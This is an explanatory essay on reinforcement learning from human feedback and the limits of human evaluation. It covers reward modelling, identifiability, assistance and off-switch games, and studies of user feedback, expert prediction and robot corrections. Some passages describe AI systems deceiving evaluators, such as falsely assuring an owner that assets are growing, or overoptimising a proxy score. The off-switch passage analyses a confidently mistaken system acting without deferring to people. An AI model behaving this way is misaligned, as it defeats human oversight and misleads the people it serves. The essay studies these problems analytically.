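# Human feedback as an alignment signal, and the limits of human evaluation

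## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as giving helpful answers, keeping the important points in a summary, or using a kind tone. The training turns people's judgements into a number that the system learns to raise. "Human feedback" covers any reaction used this way, including a choice between two answers, a rating, a correction, a written comment or a thumbs up. It is one of the main tools of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. Its value depends on how much people's judgements reveal about what they want and how much of that information the training preserves.

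The idea comes from revealed preference theory in economics, in which economists infer what people want from what they choose. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) credit a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising the present method. They call it the central method for finetuning the leading language models at the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2-Chat. They sort the method's problems by where they arise (in the feedback, in the model fitted to it, or in the final training). They also separate problems that better practice could reduce from "fundamental" ones, which call for a different method or other safeguards, though they admit that this distinction is soft. The survey's account of how laboratories train their models is now out of date, but later work still takes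 up many of the problems it lists.

### From a choice to a score

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen while on a blood thinner. The chatbot writes two answers. Answer A says no in two sentences, explaining that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and suggesting that the user ask a pharmacist for an alternative. Answer B is longer and warmer, and assures the user that an occasional dose is fine. An evaluator reads both and picks one. "Evaluator" here means whoever supplies the judgement, whether a paid rater, an expert or the user.

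The way a developer asks for a judgement affects the answer. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert compares several interfaces. Raters for early Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to favour one response. The public comparison site Chatbot Arena allowed ties, and many products collect only a thumbs up or down. According to Lambert, though, almost everyone reduces comparisons to "chosen" and "rejected" before training on them. A rater who found response A far better than B then produces the same training label as one who found it slightly better.

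Developers next fit a reward model, a second model that takes an output and returns a score. To get from choices to scores they need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A score difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, a difference of 2 about 88%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. These probabilities depend only on the difference, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them.

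Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the model. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the evaluator's choice. If the model scores A one point above B, an evaluator who picks A adds a loss of 0.31 and one who picks B adds 1.31. If 73 evaluators in a hundred pick A and 27 pick B, the total loss is smallest when the gap between the scores is ln(73/27), or almost exactly 1. Developers fit the model so that it can score outputs no person has looked at. Lambert points out that they fit it to predict choices correctly but need it to produce a good system once they train against it, and success at the first does not guarantee success at the second.

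In the last step, developers train the policy, which is the chatbot itself regarded as a rule that turns situations into outputs. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that its outputs score higher on average, minus a penalty for drifting from the policy it started as. A common form of the quantity to be maximised is

score(y) − λ · log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the policy now gives to output y, π₀(y) is the probability before this training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1 and training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was, the penalty takes 0.23 off that answer's score. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from outputs typical of the starting policy, and its scores deserve less trust the further the outputs move from those. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about, and training too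 hard on a proxy (overoptimisation) raises the score while the results get worse. Developers usually go round the whole loop several times, collecting fresh judgements on the new policy's outputs.

### Human feedback in the models of 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several training signals. Where a correct answer exists, a program can check it, and developers reward the policy directly for a right result in mathematics or for code that passes its tests. Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, as when choosing the better of two poems or the kinder of two tones. Some comparisons don't need a person. A developer can ask for a description of the ocean with and without an instruction to write in lowercase, and automatically prefer the response that follows the instruction. With AI feedback, a model compares outputs in place of a human evaluator. Lambert considers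 the right balance between human and AI judgement still an open question.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September, shows how one leading laboratory combines human feedback with other training methods. The company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also trained on synthetic data from other models, and it says the later training aimed to make the models behave in line with Claude's constitution, a document describing the values they should have. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, saw no meaningful change in the corresponding section for the successor released in November. People therefore still choose between outputs in the training of frontier models, but it is hard for outsiders to tell how much those choices matter relative to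 the other methods and data. Lambert calls the collection and processing of such data the most opaque part of the modern pipeline; laboratories normally keep their instructions to evaluators private, and nobody outside can check whether a finished model reflects them.

### Two senses of "reliable"

People call evaluators reliable when they are consistent, giving the same answer again or the same answer as their colleagues, but also when they are accurate, giving answers that track what matters. Developers can measure consistency far more easily than accuracy. If nine in ten evaluators prefer the warm, wrong answer about ibuprofen, and nine in ten prefer it again the following week, they are highly consistent, but the reward model will learn from them that the dangerous answer is better by about 2.2 points.

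Averaging more judgements cancels out noise, meaning errors that are independent of one another, but not bias, meaning errors that lean in one direction. If each evaluator picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, with independent mistakes, the majority vote of eleven evaluators is right about 92% of the time, and that of 101 evaluators is right almost always. But if something in the answers misleads everyone slightly, so that each evaluator picks the *worse* one 60% of the time, adding evaluators makes the majority more likely to be wrong, from about 75% of the time with eleven evaluators to about 98% with 101.

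Both kinds of error occur in practice. Casper and colleagues mention inattention, time pressure and payment per example, which rewards cutting corners. Some of the resulting mistakes will be noise, but Casper and colleagues also warn that mistakes can be correlated across evaluators. For example, people asked to select text that meets certain constraints may all come to favour evasive answers, since an answer with little content breaks few rules. High agreement among the raters would not expose that error, because they all share it. Finding it requires comparing their judgements with an outside standard, and no such standard is available for many of the qualities that developers use human feedback to capture.

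### What ideal feedback would settle

How much could comparisons teach a system if nothing went wrong? Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give an exact answer for an idealised setting. An agent moves through a finite set of situations by taking actions, and each step earns some reward R. A trajectory is a whole course of behaviour from start to finish (for a chatbot, one might think of an entire conversation), and its return G is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted. An evaluator compares trajectories two at a time and follows the Bradley-Terry model, with returns in the place of scores:

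P(trajectory 1 preferred to trajectory 2) = σ(β(G₁ − G₂)).

The number β, which the learner is assumed to know, measures how reliably the evaluator picks the better trajectory. The evaluator almost never picks the worse one when β is large, and chooses almost at random when β is near zero. These papers call such an evaluator "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that it can make mistakes but is less likely to when the trajectories differ more in quality.

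Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, restate the result in its simplest form. The choice probabilities for every pair of possible trajectories determine the return of every trajectory up to a single additive constant. The function σ never gives the same output for two different inputs, so it can be inverted to recover the difference in return from the probability of a choice. Any trajectory can then serve as the reference, with its return set to zero. With β at 1, a trajectory that beats the reference 73% of the time has a return of one, and a trajectory that beats it 12% of the time has a return of minus two.

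The zero point stays unknown, but this does not affect which policy is best, because adding the same amount to every trajectory changes every policy's expected return by that amount. Even an evaluator who could never state their values and is often wrong in single cases would supply enough information to determine the ideal behaviour.

Comparisons of whole trajectories do not determine the reward of each separate step. Reward can be shifted between the steps of a trajectory without changing any choice, and Skalse and colleagues characterise exactly how. Each situation s gets a number Φ(s), which is the same for all starting situations, and γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount rate. When the discounted rewards are summed over a trajectory, the additions cancel except for the one at the start, which all trajectories share. Optimal policies also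 stay the same. The data also do not determine the rewards of steps that the agent could never reach. This second gap matters more, because if developers use a learned reward in an environment with very different reachable situations, the comparisons provide no guarantee about it there, and the scores depend mostly on how the learning algorithm generalises.

Oddly, error-free comparisons reveal less than these noisy ones, as Skalse and colleagues show, because the frequency of mistakes indicates how far apart two outcomes are in value. If an evaluator always prefers outcome A to B and B to C, the choices reveal only the order. That isn't enough to determine whether an agent should take B for certain or a coin toss between A and C. If the evaluator instead picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 95% of the time, the gaps in value are about 1 and 3. With C set at zero, B is worth 3 and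 the coin toss is worth 2, so the agent should take B. If the two percentages are swapped, the order stays the same but B is worth only 1, so the agent should take the coin toss.

### What the result takes for granted

The same example shows that the exact form of the errors matters a great deal, as Skalse and colleagues stress. Suppose the evaluator makes mistakes through lapses of attention, and picks the better outcome 90% of the time whether the gap is large or tiny. These errors are independent, and with enough comparisons the learner will rank A, B and C correctly. But if it assumes the Bradley-Terry model and sees each pair equally often, it will place B exactly halfway between A and C, wherever B really lies and however many comparisons it sees. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people are not Boltzmann-rational evaluators. They keep the assumption because it is optimistic,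 and they expect practical problems to be at least as bad as those they derive from it.

The guarantee also requires the probability of each choice, which means asking people about every pair many times. A thousand outputs make 499,500 pairs. Skalse and colleagues name finite data as a limit of their analysis, and collecting data is also expensive. According to Lambert, a typical contract for human data costs around $500,000, and the buyer throws away much of the first batches while the parties work out what they want. A reward model has to generalise from the pairs people judged to the rest, and the theorem does not guarantee how well it does that.

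The evaluator must also see everything relevant to a trajectory's value. Lang and colleagues studied what happens under partial observation, when people judge a system after seeing only part of what it did.

The mathematics treats the comparisons as expressing the values of one evaluator with one fixed set of preferences. Lang and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, giving their evaluator a single reward function that doesn't vary with mood. Lambert doubts that real preferences meet the conditions for being represented by a single number. Preferences drift during and after data collection, change with the framing of the question, and can be circular. If an evaluator usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores will reproduce the pattern. Preferences also combine many evaluative dimensions, the separate respects in which an output can be better or worse, such as accuracy,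 kindness or later benefit to the user. One evaluator may choose the ibuprofen answer for its accuracy and another for its kindness, but the reward model receives only their choices, without the reasons.

Skalse and colleagues assume a learner that finds some reward function consistent with the data. But a reward model that cannot represent what evaluators respond to will learn the closest pattern it can represent, however many comparisons it gets and even if those comparisons contain the necessary information.

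The theorem also assumes that the policy does not change the evaluator's choice probabilities while the learner is observing them. This condition is easy to miss because the policy does not appear in the formula for the evaluator's choices. In use, however, a policy can influence the person who judges it. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that they are growing. They exclude such cases by assuming that what the evaluator observes depends only on the state of the world and not directly on the agent's actions. The identifiability result therefore does not cover a policy that can raise its score by changing what the evaluator believes or wants.

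## The argument that people supply information the system lacks

AI models now match or beat many evaluators at writing, programming and checking facts, so a developer might wonder what people's judgements still add. One answer is that people respond to things the system cannot observe, such as what they wanted, how an answer affected them and what happened when they acted on it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

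1. Outcomes are better or worse in respects that the system does not observe.
2. People have access to some of those respects.
3. People's responses to the system's outputs depend partly on them.
4. So the responses carry information about those respects that the system does not otherwise have.

Suppose one in five users who ask a chatbot for a pasta recipe is vegan, and nothing in the request reveals it. The chatbot offers a recipe with cheese. Vegans reject it 90% of the time, and other users reject it 10% of the time for other reasons. Before the user responds, the probability that they are vegan is 20%. It rises to 69% if they reject the recipe and falls below 3% if they accept it. If vegans and other users rejected the recipe equally often, their reactions would provide no information about who is vegan.

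Let X be everything the system observes, V the part of an outcome's value that it does not observe, and H the person's response. The conclusion is that the conditional mutual information I(V; H | X) is greater than zero, meaning that someone who already knows X still learns something about V by seeing H. The premises don't determine how much they learn, which depends on how strongly people's responses vary with V among cases that look identical to the system.

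The information the system lacks falls roughly into four groups. The simplest is private preferences, such as the vegan user's. Felt experience is what an output is like for the person who receives it. For example, two explanations of a diagnosis may contain the same facts, but one of them frightens the patient. Local context is what people know about their own surroundings. A user may know that a cheerful email drafted by the chatbot would hurt a colleague who has just lost a promotion. Real-world results come later, as when a tap still drips after someone follows the instructions for mending it.

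The second premise depends heavily on who has this information and when. The patient knows at once that the explanation was frightening, but someone who rates the plumbing instructions on first reading doesn't yet know whether they will fix the dripping tap. A paid rater who compares answers to a stranger's question doesn't know the stranger's diet, colleagues or plumbing, and can offer only their own taste and expertise. The argument therefore supports feedback from the person affected much more strongly than it supports comparisons by paid raters, although developers use both. A system can also get the missing information without anyone judging its answers, because a user can mention being vegan and a system that runs its own code can detect a crash itself. Even when people have the information, their feedback may not be useful, because they can miss things and the system may be unable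 to represent what they are responding to.

### A game in which only the human knows the goal

Researchers give the argument a formal shape in the assistance game, which Alan Fern and colleagues introduced in 2014 and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, under other names. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game between a human and an assistant who act in the same environment and share one reward,

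R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the environment, a_H and a_R are the two players' actions, and θ stands for the goal. The human knows θ. The assistant sees only the states and the past actions, so it has to infer θ from what the human does. A good assistant is one that makes the expected sum of the shared rewards, with later ones discounted, as large as possible.

An answer that fools evaluators can score well in RLHF, but the reward in an assistance game depends on the human's actual goal, θ, so the assistant gains nothing by making the human falsely believe that a task has succeeded. It can gain by asking a question whose answer narrows down what θ is.

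The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described in 2017, applies this to the question of when a system should let a person stop it. Suppose an action is worth 10 to the human if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and doing nothing is worth 0. The system assigns probability p to the action being good. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. The human approves a good action and stops a bad one, each with probability q.

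Acting without asking is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 10(2p − 1). If the system defers, a good action goes ahead with probability pq and a bad one with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), so deferring is worth 10pq − 10(1 − p)(1 − q), or 10(p + q − 1).

| System's probability that the action is good | Act without asking | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to someone right 90% of the time | Defer to someone right 55% of the time |
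|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 5.5 |

A system that is 60% sure gains a lot by deferring to someone who is right 90% of the time, and loses a little by deferring to someone who is right 55% of the time. A system that is 95% sure does better to act on its own than to defer even to the person who is right 90% of the time. Comparing the two formulas shows that deferring beats acting only when q is greater than p, and beats switching off only when q is greater than 1 − p, so the person has to be right more often than the system would be by following its own best guess. Once the system is certain, deferring can't improve on acting, and deferring to a fallible person is worse.

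The threshold depends on the stakes. If a bad action loses 100 instead of 10, a system that is 95% sure gets 4.5 on average by acting, but about 8 by deferring to the person who is right 90% of the time. Deferring also helps only if the person's answer adds information the system lacks. Someone who approves every proposal will be right 60% of the time when 60% of proposals are good, but deferring to them gives the same result as acting alone.

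The system decides whether to defer by using its own estimate of p, and errors in that estimate can matter for safety. If it assigns a 95% chance of being good to actions that are good only 60% of the time, it will act alone and earn 2 on average, although deferring to the judge who is right 90% of the time would have earned 5. The game gives a system a reason to defer if its uncertainty is well founded, but not if it is confidently mistaken about what people want.

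### Solving larger games

For years researchers could solve only toy versions, with perhaps ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in the block-building game Minecraft. A player has a plan for a house that the assistant cannot see, and there are more than 10^400 possible houses. Each time either of them places or removes a block, they gain one point if the change brings the building closer to the plan and lose one if it does not.

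A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. The assistant's early guesses about the house were usually wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a network to predict both the plan and the player's next actions, and used those predictions to search ahead, as a chess program does. A simulated player needed 245 building actions when working alone and 179 with this assistant, which built about a quarter of the house. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper saved the player only four actions.

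Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than without it. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it handled corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it went on to remove others like them. Such a correction counts as human feedback here, and the assistant used it to infer something about parts of the plan that the player had not yet touched.

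The method relied on a stock of finished houses to calculate the true reward during training, and on recordings of people playing to model how people act. Developers seldom have comparable data. The recordings were important because simulated players that simply pursued the goal efficiently were poor predictors of real ones. For a chatbot, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using written task descriptions as goals, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the conversation achieved the task. Deceiving the simulated user would earn no reward, but training would depend on the second model judging success correctly.

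*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a human and an assistant can do when they interact repeatedly and have to learn each other's signals. In each round the human has a private preference and takes an action, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The human's action both earns reward and gives the assistant information. The paper presents learning procedures whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient procedure can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

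That limit comes from the difficulty of the computation, but there is also a simpler one in the signal itself. A thumbs up or thumbs down lets a person send only two different messages. If the person has four equally likely wishes that call for four different responses, even a code that the person and the system agree on perfectly will satisfy them only half the time.

These guarantees also require the human to follow a prescribed learning procedure, which real users won't do, and the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. When preferences can depend on earlier rounds, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning to assist well. So the guarantees do not yet cover an assistant that changes what its user wants.

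### What users' corrections add

Chatbot users often correct an answer in passing, by rephrasing a request or pointing out a mistake. Earlier researchers found that answers rewritten using these remarks scored worse than answers rewritten from scratch. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, suspected that the scoring was at fault rather than the feedback.

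The researchers began with 500 hard questions in areas such as programming, mathematics and logic, each with a strong answer. A model, Gemini 3 Flash, then made four damaged versions of each answer, for a total of 2,000 cases. One version reversed a cause and its effect, one left out an essential detail, one swapped a name for a related but wrong one, and one inverted a logical condition. In one example, a database command for deleting inactive accounts lost the condition that limited it to those accounts, so it would delete every account. The same model also wrote a remark, in the role of a user, explaining how to fix the error. Another 1,000 cases came from real conversations in which users had criticised an answer.

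A large model, Gemini 3 Flash again, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, then each tried to improve every flawed answer, once with the feedback and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the problem. It also judged which of the two revisions was better, without seeing the feedback. The last column below covers only the cases in which the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not, so a competent judge should have picked the one made with feedback every time.

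| Cases | Model | Fixed with feedback | Fixed without feedback | Judge picked the only fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged answers | Large | 95.6% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| Damaged answers | Small | 77.9% | 42.7% | 80.9% |
| Real conversations | Large | 89% | 70% | 34% |
| Real conversations | Small | 53% | 26% | 54% |

Feedback helped in every row, and it helped the small model most. (Elsewhere the paper gives the small model's results on damaged answers as 80.8% and 49.2%, which makes the gain slightly smaller.) The judge often missed the improvement. For the large model's revisions in real conversations, it preferred the unrepaired answer or declared a tie in about two cases out of three, so anyone who relied on it would have concluded that the feedback did harm.

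Don-Yehiya and colleagues speculate that the judge misses these repairs because the feedback contains something absent from the model's weights. One of their checks fits this idea. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it picked the repaired answer 87.7% of the time for flaws it could fix unaided, but 72.2% of the time for flaws it had needed feedback to fix.

Other results in the paper favour a more ordinary explanation. When a judge compared an original answer with a damaged copy that was otherwise identical, it picked the original at least 96.6% of the time. It could evidently recognise these errors, but overlooked them when the two revisions also differed in layout, tone and length. The large model repaired 86.3% of the damaged answers without feedback, and in a smaller test, telling it only that something was wrong raised this to 89.7%. Most of the time, then, the feedback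 on damaged answers pointed the model to an error it was able to find, which is useful but a smaller contribution than supplying facts the model could not have had.

Real conversations should be the better test, because the model that wrote the synthetic remarks had also inserted the errors and had exact information about how to undo them. But the measurements on real conversations are much less certain. Human annotators agreed well with the automatic check on the damaged answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but kappa was only 0.24 on real conversations. Both rows for real conversations, including the judge's failures, depend on that check.

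The researchers also removed feedback that would not apply to every user asking the same question, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The filter kept 47.9% of the real feedback. It suited their goal of improving answers for everyone, but it removed most of the private preferences that people are best placed to supply. The experiment is good evidence that corrections help models fix mistakes and that model judges can undervalue the result. It leaves the stronger claim, about information that only the user has, largely untested.

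### If the system can predict the response

The main objection to the argument is that a system able to predict people's responses does not need to collect them. If it can forecast what a person or a committee would think of a proposal, it can treat the forecast as the feedback. Forecasting costs less than paying people to respond, and the system can consult a forecast before every action. On this view, human feedback is necessary only until the system has learned how people respond.

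The objection is correct only for responses that depend entirely on what the system observes. In the pasta example, a perfect forecaster of the whole population would know that 26% of users reject the recipe with cheese. That figure doesn't reveal whether a particular user is vegan, but if the user rejects the recipe, it becomes much more likely that they are. To predict that user's response, the system needs other evidence about their diet, such as their earlier conversations. With enough of those, it may rarely have to ask, which is consistent with the argument that the need for feedback should shrink as less is hidden from the system.

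A defender of human feedback can add that someone has to check the system's predictions of what people would say. A system that consults only those predictions will not find out that they have gone wrong, or that people have changed their minds. Checking takes far fewer responses than training does. A thousand new responses, randomly chosen, can measure an accuracy of 90% to within about two percentage points. So the objection does show that a capable system needs fewer human judgements, perhaps far fewer, but the system still needs some.

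*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well current models predict expert judgement. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals that a model had written. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher, strongly confident after discussion, scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores matched that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the other models were close to chance. Baig, Joren and Benton think future models could close the gap.

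Some of the gap arises because the models gave too much weight to the question that motivated each proposal. Both the models and the researchers were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60%, Fable 5 was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on the pairs that shared one by 17 percentage points. This looks more like a bias that developers could train away than a lack of knowledge about what researchers value.

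The human side of the comparison is also weak. Before discussion and without the confidence filter, two researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. The schedule that Baig and colleagues describe allowed about six minutes of solo reading per proposal and four of discussion. The benchmark measures agreement among researchers, since nobody carried out the projects to see which were worth doing. The researchers' answers contained something that the models failed to predict, but the test cannot show whether it was insight into good research or shared habits.

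Models do better at research problems that an experiment can settle than at forecasting what a research community will do. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how much computing each needed to reach a given result by designing experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best experts' attempts, with an estimated 2.3 times their efficiency. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. Their weakness in these tests is therefore in predicting what particular people will choose or approve, rather than in research generally.

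The evidence is mixed on whether models can predict judgments that draw on felt experience, where prediction might be expected to fail most clearly. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) used ratings of 347 photographs by 511 people, who scored beauty from 1 to 9 and marked on a body map where they felt something. It put similar questions to three leading models of mid-2025. The models' average beauty ratings were strongly correlated with the human averages, though about 1.3 points higher. The models' ratings were closer to an individual's rating than another randomly chosen person's rating was, but not as close as the average of all the people who rated the image.

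The models' answers about bodily sensation did not match people's. People who found an image beautiful tended to report sensations in the upper abdomen. The models showed no such link, and many associated beauty with weaker sensations in the hands and feet. Abe and colleagues suggest that people describe internal sensations too rarely and inconsistently for a model to learn them from text. They also mention that developers have trained some models not to imply that they have bodies, and that people answered by clicking on a picture while the models gave numbers for seven body parts. The models tested in the study are now old.

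The beauty ratings matter more to the argument about feedback than the findings about abdomens do. A model with no experience of beauty came closer to a person's own rating than a stranger did. The model's forecast may therefore be a better substitute for the user's rating than paying a stranger to rate images on the user's behalf. The user's own rating still adds information missing from both the forecast and the stranger's rating, because people's ratings differed more from each other than from the models' forecasts.

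### When a response helps to settle what is good

All of this treats a response as evidence. The recipe was wrong for the vegan user before they rejected it, and the rejection only revealed that fact. Some philosophers think human responses can do more. In *Human in the Loop!*, Ruth Chang discusses what she calls hard choices, in which a person can compare two options but finds that neither is better and that they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Choosing between becoming a physician and becoming an architect may be a hard choice, since each career is better in some respects and the two are similar in value overall.

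A standard test, described in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025), distinguishes this from a tie by slightly improving one of the options. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for architects would make architecture the better choice. Often, though, the person remains as undecided as before.

The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this. Suppose that people split evenly between options A and B, that 73% prefer an improved version of A to the original, and that people still split evenly between the improved version and B. The first split implies that A and B have equal scores, and the 73% preference implies that the improved version scores one point higher than A. Under the model, 73% of people should then prefer the improved version to B as well, but only half do. With equal data on each pair, the best fit places the improved version about 0.3 points above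 B and the original about 0.3 points below. The reward model then predicts that 58% of people prefer B to the original A, although people split evenly between them.

If options are on a par, more information won't produce an answer, because there is no hidden ranking to find. In her wider work, Chang argues that people can settle such a choice by committing to one option, and that the commitment can give them a new reason to favour it. Wang agrees that people can form a preference by deliberating, without learning any new fact.

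This gives a different kind of reply to the prediction objection. Suppose a system correctly forecasts that a student would commit to architecture if she thought it over. If her commitment is what makes architecture the better career for her, it is not better until she commits, and a system that enrols her because of the forecast has skipped the step that would have made the decision right. Chang therefore proposes designing machines that recognise hard choices and bring in a human to make them. She thinks a machine may toss a coin when it is merely uncertain, but that in a hard choice nothing about the options themselves ever makes a coin toss acceptable.

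The proposal depends on contested philosophy. A minority of philosophers hold that hard choices are hard only because people don't know which option is better. If they are right, a person's response is ordinary evidence. Wang, who rejects that view, still finds nothing wrong with picking arbitrarily between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona when neither seems better.

Wang argues that current AI agents cannot identify hard choices because they are optimisers. An agent that adds up weighted objectives always produces a ranking or a tie. An agent that instead lists every option that no other option beats on all counts cannot tell hard choices from easy ones, because even a poor option can be best in some minor respect. In many settings, a machine also has no time to wait for a human. A self-driving car, for example, trades safety against comfort and progress each time it selects a path.

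If Chang is right, a hard choice about a person's own life calls for that person's response, after they have had time to think. A hired rater cannot commit on the student's behalf, and averaging the commitments of a hundred other students would not tell her which career to choose. Chang's view does not imply that commitments can settle matters of fact, such as whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner.

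## When the system cannot represent what people are responding to

A system that learns from human responses can interpret them only through its features, the measurable properties of an outcome that can change the outcome's score. When people respond to a property outside that set, the system either treats the response as error and learns nothing, or attributes it to another property that changed at the same time and learns something false. This can happen even when the response contains exactly the information the system lacks.

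### A push that the robot cannot explain

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues studied this problem with a robot arm that carries a cup to a table (*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, 2020). In their opening example, a person wants the cup to stay close to the table and pushes the arm down. The robot has no feature for distance from the table, so none of the goals it can consider explains the push.

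Robots of this kind usually give each movement a cost, which is a weighted sum of its features. The list of weights, θ, stands for the person's goal, and the robot infers it from how people move the arm. It assumes that people make errors but tend towards movements with a low cost:

P(u | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β · C_θ(u)),

where u is the push and C_θ(u) is the cost, under goal θ, of the movement that results. As in the Boltzmann-rational model of comparisons, people act almost perfectly when β is high and at random when it is zero. Earlier methods fixed β in advance. A robot that uses them can be unsure which of its goals is correct, but it never considers that all of them might be wrong.

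Bobu and colleagues had the robot infer β as well. It holds a belief b(θ, β) in each combination of a goal and a value of β, and after each push it calculates

b′(θ, β) = P(u | θ, β) · b(θ, β) / Z.

The robot multiplies its belief in each combination by the probability of the push under that combination, then divides by Z, the sum of the results, so that the beliefs add up to one again. If no goal explains the pushes well, belief moves towards low values of β for every goal. A low β can mean that the person is careless, or that they are being careful about something the robot has no feature for.

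Suppose the robot's only feature is distance from a laptop. A person can push its arm left (away from the laptop), right (towards it) or down (which keeps the distance the same). If the goal is to avoid the laptop, these pushes have costs of −1, 1 and 0. The robot considers two goals, avoiding the laptop and approaching it (which reverses the costs), and two values of β, 0 and 2. All four combinations are equally likely at first. A push down has a probability of 12% under either goal when β is 2, and 33% when β is 0. One push down therefore raises the robot's belief that β is 0 from 50% to 74%, and three raise it to 96%. Its beliefs about which goal is right don't change. It could then stop and ask what the person wants, or ignore the pushes and carry on.

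Real pushes are less precise, because someone who turns a tilted cup upright will also move the arm a little. A robot that assumes every push concerns a feature it represents will treat the accidental movement as an instruction. Bobu and colleagues tested this with twelve participants, who corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In some tasks the robot lacked the relevant feature, and with β fixed, attempts to straighten the cup could change how high the robot carried it. The robot that estimated β stayed significantly closer to the intended movement in these tasks, and did no worse when it had the right feature.

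Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes with the new method. They did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted, which makes sense because ignoring an unexplained push protects what the robot has already learned but doesn't teach it to hold the cup upright.

### When the wrong feature fits

The warning sign fails when a feature the robot lacks varies together with one it has. Bobu and colleagues asked twelve people to guide the arm while keeping the cup away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for that distance. From one starting position, none of the robot's goals explained the demonstrations, and it inferred a low β. From another, some demonstrations also kept the cup away from a laptop, and after one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. The same thing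 happens in the simplified example if the person's body and the laptop are on the same side. Three pushes to the left raise the robot's belief in "avoid the laptop" to 95%, although the person never thought about the laptop.

When the robot used all twelve demonstrations together, its confidence in the laptop explanation fell, because some people had moved the cup away from their bodies without avoiding the laptop. A low β did not always indicate a missing feature either. When people demonstrated keeping the cup near the table, they lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favoured dropping it to table height at once. Their sensible movements therefore looked like poor attempts to satisfy a feature the robot did have.

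Giving the robot more features leaves fewer dimensions missing but makes each remaining gap harder to detect. According to Bobu and colleagues, a richer set of hypotheses is more likely to contain one that explains any single response fairly well, so the robot treats the effect of a missing dimension as slight noise. They think only much more human input can solve this, because eventually no single hypothesis will fit everything people do.

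### What this implies for language models

Reward models for chatbots have a similar form to the robot's cost function. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers usually add a linear layer on top of a language model's final layer. The score is θ · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a long list of numbers that the language model computes from the prompt x and the answer y.

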